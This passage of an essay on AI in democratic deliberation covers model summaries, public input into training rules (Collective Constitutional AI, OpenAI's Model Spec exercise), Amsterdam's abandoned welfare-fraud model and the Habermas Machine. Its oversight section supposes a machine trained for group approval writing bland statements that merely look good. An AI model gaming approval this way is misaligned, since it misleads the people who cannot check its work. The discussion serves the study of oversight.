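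This objection has less force against Špecián's proposal, because his assembly still debates and votes. Opponents of the pharmacists' bill would lose to a visible majority of elected members. But advice involves summarising, so Lazar and Manuali's criticisms of machine summaries apply directly. They cite an analysis in which models subtly but significantly changed the meaning of public comments to an American government agency. They add that models reproduce common points well but tend to miss rare and important ones, such as a warning from a few people whom a policy would seriously harm.

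Human officials make such mistakes too, but Lazar and Manuali argue that different officials' biases are likely to cancel out over many summaries and that a person can be held to account, whereas one model's bias can affect every summary it writes. This is the independence problem at an earlier stage, because if 501 members read summaries by the same model, a concern it left out may never reach the debate.

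They would rather use models in the informal public sphere, where citizens find information, argue and hold their leaders to account. A model could explain a bill in plain language, translate it or help someone find the right government service. This keeps models out of the vote, but it doesn't remove the risk of shared errors. If millions of citizens ask the same model about the pharmacists' bill, they may all bring the same mistake to their representatives.

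### Questions without a correct answer

The jury theorem assumes that one answer is correct whatever the voters think. Whether the bill would reduce emergency visits has a correct answer, even if nobody knows it yet. How much extra antibiotic resistance is acceptable in return for faster treatment is a different kind of question, because people who know all the facts can still disagree if they care about different things or would face different harms.

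On such questions there may be no error for voting to cancel, and even a small influence from a model can decide the vote. Suppose 240 members would support the bill on reflection and 261 would oppose it. If the model's framing makes quicker treatment seem more important and 11 opponents change sides, the bill passes by 251 to 250. Those 11 members are just over 2% of the assembly, far below the one-sixth that it took to mislead a competent assembly about a fact.

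When an assembly separates facts from values, its votes on the facts can conflict with its vote on the bill. Suppose members agree to pass the bill only if it is safe and would reduce emergency visits. One-third believe both claims, one-third believe only that it is safe, and one-third believe only that it would reduce visits. Two-thirds of the assembly accept each claim, but only one-third accept both. The assembly would pass the bill if it voted on the claims separately and reject it if it voted on the bill itself. Somebody has to choose the procedure, and an adviser that suggests how to divide the question can affect the result.

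Value imposition is more worrying because a few private companies control the most capable models. Špecián's conference abstract *Democratizing Expertise* replies that a model that is hard to control is also hard to use for the owner's ends. This offers an assembly little reassurance, because the owner's lack of control does not give legislators control, and the model's values may suit neither.

Even on factual questions, an assembly needs some way to tell whether its members are more reliable with the model or without it. Critics of epistemic democracy point out that nobody can measure p without already knowing the right answers. A partial solution is to use questions whose answers will later be known. Before the vote, members and models could each forecast the number of emergency visits in the bill's first year, and the assembly could later compare the forecasts with the actual number.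 After a few dozen such forecasts, it would have a rough idea of whose judgement to trust on similar questions. But it could not use these counts to determine how much weight the model should have given to future patients.

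## Can public participation in a model's design and oversight correct it?

Public participation can change the values a model follows and let people challenge the decision to use it at all, but none of the studies below shows it reducing factual errors. Citizens have as strong a claim as any expert to decide how much weight a model that gives medical advice should give to future patients, but they are less likely than an expert to notice a wrong dose of nitrofurantoin. If a city should not be scoring its residents for possible fraud, improving the model's values or accuracy will not make the scoring acceptable.

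### How public statements became training rules

Constitutional AI is a training method in which developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses them to choose the better reply from each pair. Those choices train a reward model, much as physicians' choices do in other projects. Whoever writes the principles therefore influences which replies the training favours.

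In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) let members of the public write the principles used to train a language model. The researchers, mainly from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and geography. The survey company's tools did not let them balance the sample by race. They also screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

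Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples, and each person had to vote on about 30 before adding any. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and requests that a constitution could not fulfil, such as having the AI report illegal activity, which left 275 statements.

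Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted, one nearly twice the size of the other. Each statement received a score for "group-aware consensus":

share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to enter the constitution. If 86% of each group agreed, it would score 0.74 and pass. If 95% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one agreed, overall support would still be about 86%, but the statement would score 0.67 and fail.

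*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The score partly addresses this objection, since a large majority cannot outvote a smaller group that the software has identified. But it doesn't protect minorities spread across both groups. If disabled people made up 5% of each group and all of them rejected a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would still score 0.90.

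The researchers merged similar statements and kept the highest-scoring ones until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. They then reworded each as an instruction. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful." About half of the ideas matched Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

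Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. To measure bias, they asked questions that didn't contain enough information to answer and checked whether the model filled the gap with a stereotype. The model trained on the public's constitution was less biased in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement for disability. The two models did about equally well on general knowledge and school mathematics. Human raters found them similarly helpful but slightly preferred the model trained on Anthropic's constitution for harmlessness, by 22 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons.

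The result suggests that the public can write workable rules that don't make a model less capable. It is weaker evidence that the public's rules reduced the bias, because the researchers trained only one model on each constitution and didn't directly test whether either model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet studied how closely such models follow specific principles. The two models compared here are also several generations old.

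The model trained on the public's constitution matched Americans' answers to opinion surveys less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every political group, which the constitution's writers may not have expected. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the model followed the public's request for impartiality and so declined more often to give an opinion.

### What OpenAI did with public input

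OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how its models should behave. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries compared replies instead of proposing rules. Each person ranked four replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts on contested subjects, explained the rankings and could write criteria for a good answer.

A version of GPT-5 ranked the same replies by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is not a clean measure of support for the Spec because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the model had already learned from data on human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the document.

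OpenAI then looked for changes that would reduce the disagreements. An AI system proposed some, and a researcher who had read the participants' explanations proposed others. The researcher recognised that people wanted models to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated method missed this preference. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. Nobody asked the participants whether the final wording expressed what they had meant.

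In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published the roughly 15,000 criteria from this exercise, which cover 986 prompts, along with a short version containing up to four compatible criteria per prompt. In a test with 982 people, some of them new to the project, participants preferred the reply that scored higher on these criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The criteria therefore capture some of what people want, though individuals often disagree. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects dominant perspectives, a problem that majority votes among raters also create.

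### Participation and factual errors

The public's constitution in Huang and colleagues' study included a rule against hallucination, which required the model to choose the response least likely to provide information without high confidence that it was valid. When the researchers typed this rule into the chat, the model trained on it replied in agreement, but that doesn't show that the model follows the rule. It scored 72.3% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 72.4% for the other model. The test doesn't measure how often a model invents facts in conversation, so the rule's effect on hallucination remains unknown.

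OpenAI's exercise could not answer the question either, because the company chose prompts for which the ideal reply was a matter of opinion.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which members of the public effectively identified low-quality information, both through Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add context to posts, and through crowd-sourced checking in Taiwan. In both cases, people checked particular claims and could look for sources. A similar arrangement might catch errors in a model's advice, especially where ordinary people know more than experts about local services or how a form works in practice. But these studies did not test whether crowds' corrections made a model more accurate.

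### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

In Amsterdam, welfare recipients tried to stop a model before the city used it. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city developed Smart Check, a model that scored benefit applications and flagged some for investigation. It used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and was trained on 3,400 past investigations. The city had chosen a type of model whose calculations people could inspect, so Smart Check was not a black box.

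The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the applications it investigated. An investigation can harm an applicant even if it finds nothing, because officials may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home, and payments may arrive late.

In late 2021 the city presented the plan to its Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the Council objected that treating age as a sign of possible fraud was discriminatory and that the city lacked democratic control over its algorithms. It also considered using personal data this way disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In March 2022 it advised the city to stop. The developers removed age and some other variables but continued the project.

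Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole Council would ever have supported it. Similar opposition exists outside Amsterdam. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of its use in welfare decisions.

The first tests showed why the Council had been right to worry about bias. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that analysed the model, published figures from which the following numbers per 1,000 applicants come:

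| Applicants | Flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 346 | 137 | 39.6% |
| Non-Dutch | 530 | 177 | 33.3% |

Which group the model appeared biased against depended on the measure. It wrongly flagged more non-Dutch applicants, but its flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong. When groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, reducing one gap can widen the other. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This was a value judgment, and another city could reasonably have chosen differently.

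The developers then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants whose cases had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones. They did the reverse for cases that had not deserved it. In tests, this removed most of the gap by nationality but widened a gap the city had not examined, between full-time parents and other applicants.

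Much of this progress disappeared in a 2023 pilot on nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse Reports found that the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and that women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Investigations increased, but those prompted by the model were hardly more likely to find a problem than those started by caseworkers.

The city's research platform describes the model more favourably, as apparently better than the old method, with fewer wrong flags and an inconclusive test for bias. Lighthouse Reports published more detailed evidence, though it relied on totals the city calculated. It also points out that the city could have reduced the number of flags by raising the score that triggered one. The reversal of the bias would have been harder to fix.

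In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, ended the project because the city could not be certain that it avoided discrimination. Elected councillors later endorsed his decision. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants.

The Participation Council influenced the model's variables and anticipated why it would fail, but it had no power to stop the model, and its objection alone was evidently not enough. The cancellation came 20 months after the Council's advice, and Groot Wassink acted only after the pilot. An outside adviser, Hans de Zwart, had also recommended stopping.

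Cancelling Smart Check did not make the welfare system fair. The city went back to relying on human caseworkers, who, according to its own analysis, had wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, said the group had always considered the existing system discriminatory. The city has since discontinued the council.

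### Citizens' panels with a continuing role

"Democracy in the loop" is a proposal to give citizens continuing control over AI systems instead of consulting them once. *From Efficiency to Deliberation* (Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with having a human in the loop, where one operator supervises a system but usually cannot challenge its purpose. Under the proposal, those in control include a "mini-public", a small group of citizens who reflect the wider population and discuss an issue in depth. These citizens oversee the system, contest its assumptions and call for changes as they see its effects.

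In Amsterdam, for example, such a panel could have chosen the measure of fairness, examined the pilot's results and voted on whether to continue. It would have needed access to the data, independent technical advice and the legal power to suspend the model. Without that power, it would have been in the same position as the Participation Council.

Ohren and colleagues also recommend "meaningful frictions", features that slow people down so they think about what an AI system is doing. They tried several in workshops in Brussels, Madrid, Kraków and Dublin in 2024. About 70 people in all discussed how the European Union should help workers affected by AI, with a chatbot as the expert. Participants had to agree on each question before a facilitator typed it in. They could see the 30 documents the chatbot used and choose among them.

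The workshops' shared questions led participants to discuss their assumptions before asking for solutions. Participants also criticised the chatbot's omissions and its choice of sources. Those in Kraków distrusted government documents, and those in Madrid were wary of news media. Their scepticism is encouraging because people often accept confident advice too readily. But the evidence consists of field notes and interviews with facilitators, and the researchers had no comparison group. The participants were not representative of the public, and they had no authority over any system in use. The workshops therefore tested a method for discussing AI advice more than they tested public oversight of an algorithm.

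### A machine that drafts common ground

AI can also be used in the participatory process. The Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is a Google DeepMind system designed to write a statement that people with different views can all support. Tessler and colleagues use a 2024 experiment that several of them carried out to explain how it works.

Participants first write short opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32. A second model predicts how each participant would rank them, based on that person's opinion. The software then combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes in an election. Participants see the winning drafts, rank them and write criticisms of the top one. The system uses the criticisms to produce revised statements, and the group votes again.

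Suppose five people have three statements to choose from: A supports the change, B proposes a local trial and C opposes the change. Two people rank them A, B, C. Two rank them C, B, A, and the fifth ranks them B, A, C. B has the fewest first choices, but it wins because it beats A and C by three votes to two when compared with each separately. The method can select a compromise that would lose if only first choices were counted.

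This depends on predicting the rankings correctly. Statement A would win instead if the model wrongly predicted that the fifth person would rank the statements A, B, C. Tessler and colleagues warn that predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views. They suggest letting participants see and correct their predicted rankings.

In the experiment, groups of up to five people in Britain endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators. The machine wrote its statements in seconds, while the mediators took several minutes. Participants approved of the revised statements more than the first drafts, and groups were less divided after the process. The first drafts weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave minority opinions somewhat more weight. Results were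 similar in a demographically representative British sample.

These findings concern agreement, not accuracy. The designers chose not to have the machine judge the quality of the information in people's opinions. If all five participants believed the same false figure about young voters, a faithful statement of their common ground could repeat it. Tessler and colleagues propose adding expert material or an AI assistant that searches for evidence, but an assistant could introduce its own errors into every participant's opinion.

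### Who can check a summary of a thousand opinions?

Five people can read one another's opinions and judge whether a machine-written statement reflects them. Reading 1,000 opinions of 100 words each would take nearly seven hours at 250 words a minute, and the reader would then have to remember enough to compare them with the statement. In a group that large, participants can check whether the statement includes their own opinion, but not whether the machine has invented a concern nobody raised or exaggerated a popular one.

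Asking people whether they like the result doesn't solve this. Tessler and colleagues point out that a machine trained to win endorsement from large groups might write short, bland statements that almost everyone could accept. As with physicians' ratings, approval from people who cannot check the work can reward an answer that merely looks good.

One remedy is to have a second model look for faults in the statement and a person check each criticism against the participants' opinions. For instance, the model might flag that the statement mentions school timetables although no participant did, which the person could confirm with a search. In a 2022 study that Tessler and colleagues cite, such criticisms helped people find more flaws in summaries. The second model can still miss an omission, particularly if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

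Task decomposition instead divides the work into pieces small enough for people to check. Tessler and colleagues imagine 100 virtual tables of ten people each. The machine writes a statement for each table, combines these statements in ten groups of ten, and then combines the ten results. This produces 111 statements, each based on only ten texts. A participant could read the ten opinions behind a table's statement in about four minutes.

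Decomposition makes checking easier but can filter out a minority's concerns. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people share a concern and are seated at random, and each statement includes a point only if at least three of its ten sources raise it. The concern would appear in about seven of the 100 table statements and almost certainly not in the final one. Publishing the intermediate statements would let others see that it had been dropped. Organisers could also require the machine to carry dissenting views forward to the next stage.

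The 2024 experiment did not test groups of this size, and Tessler and colleagues call for trials of the method before governments rely on it.

### Who takes part, and who decides?

Critics doubt that a sample of citizens can represent everyone a model affects. Huang and colleagues' participants were all Americans who already knew something about AI, and OpenAI's could all read English. Ohren and colleagues cite an algorithm that, on grounds of fairness, left people from Pacific island states out of the Global Assembly, a citizens' assembly, although climate change affects those states severely. Quotas and random selection can improve a sample, but proportional representation may still give few seats to the people most at risk. If 4% of a city's residents receive welfare, a representative panel of 50 will include two recipients on average. For a model like Smart Check, a council of recipients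 is a better source of objections, though a representative panel has a better claim to decide for the city.

Company control is a more serious problem. Anthropic's researchers helped choose the example statements, the moderation rules and the cut-off for the public constitution. OpenAI chose the prompts and decided which proposals to accept, and it can rewrite its Model Spec at any time. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the Spec around five core values.

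The companies have some reasonable defenses. OpenAI's reviewers considered risks that participants did not see, such as mass political manipulation, and participants had judged each reply without weighing conflicting principles. Both companies also published data from their exercises, so outsiders can look for views that the final rules ignored, although being able to comment only afterwards does not give them a share of control.

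A company can learn what people fear from a survey without giving them a vote on what it does about those fears, however many people it asks. Anthropic (2026), for example, surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans about AI and found that 64% feared job losses and 56% feared becoming mentally dependent on it.

Austin (2026) argues in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that a handful of executives and officials are making decisions about AI governance without political accountability. Landemore (2026) proposes in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. This independence would stop a company from choosing which questions the assembly considers, but the assembly would still need some government to enforce its decisions.

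Another criticism is that participation can turn a political conflict into a technical problem. Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted Amsterdam to deal with living costs, paperwork and its distrust of welfare recipients, while the city asked them about the variables in a fraud model. De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. A panel that is only allowed to adjust a model cannot choose that alternative. Similarly, when a machine is used to find common ground, the wording that both sides can accept may hide a conflict of interests.

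Defenders of technical work can reply that it sometimes exposes a political problem. Amsterdam discovered the bias in its caseworkers' decisions because it was testing its fraud model, Smart Check. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials. That is a good reason to test both officials and models, but it doesn't settle whether the city should have built a fraud model. Elected councillors should have debated that much earlier. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, learned of Smart Check only in the month its pilot was due to begin.

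Participation can settle such conflicts when participants have real influence over the rules. Tessler and colleagues describe how patients, doctors and advocates in the United States helped replace the system for allocating donated kidneys, which had seemed unfair to some patients. The new algorithm weighs ten factors, and medical practitioners and patient groups praised it. But the process took 20 years. Smart Check went from design to cancellation in about four years, so citizens who want to influence a similar model need a panel that already exists when a city proposes the model.
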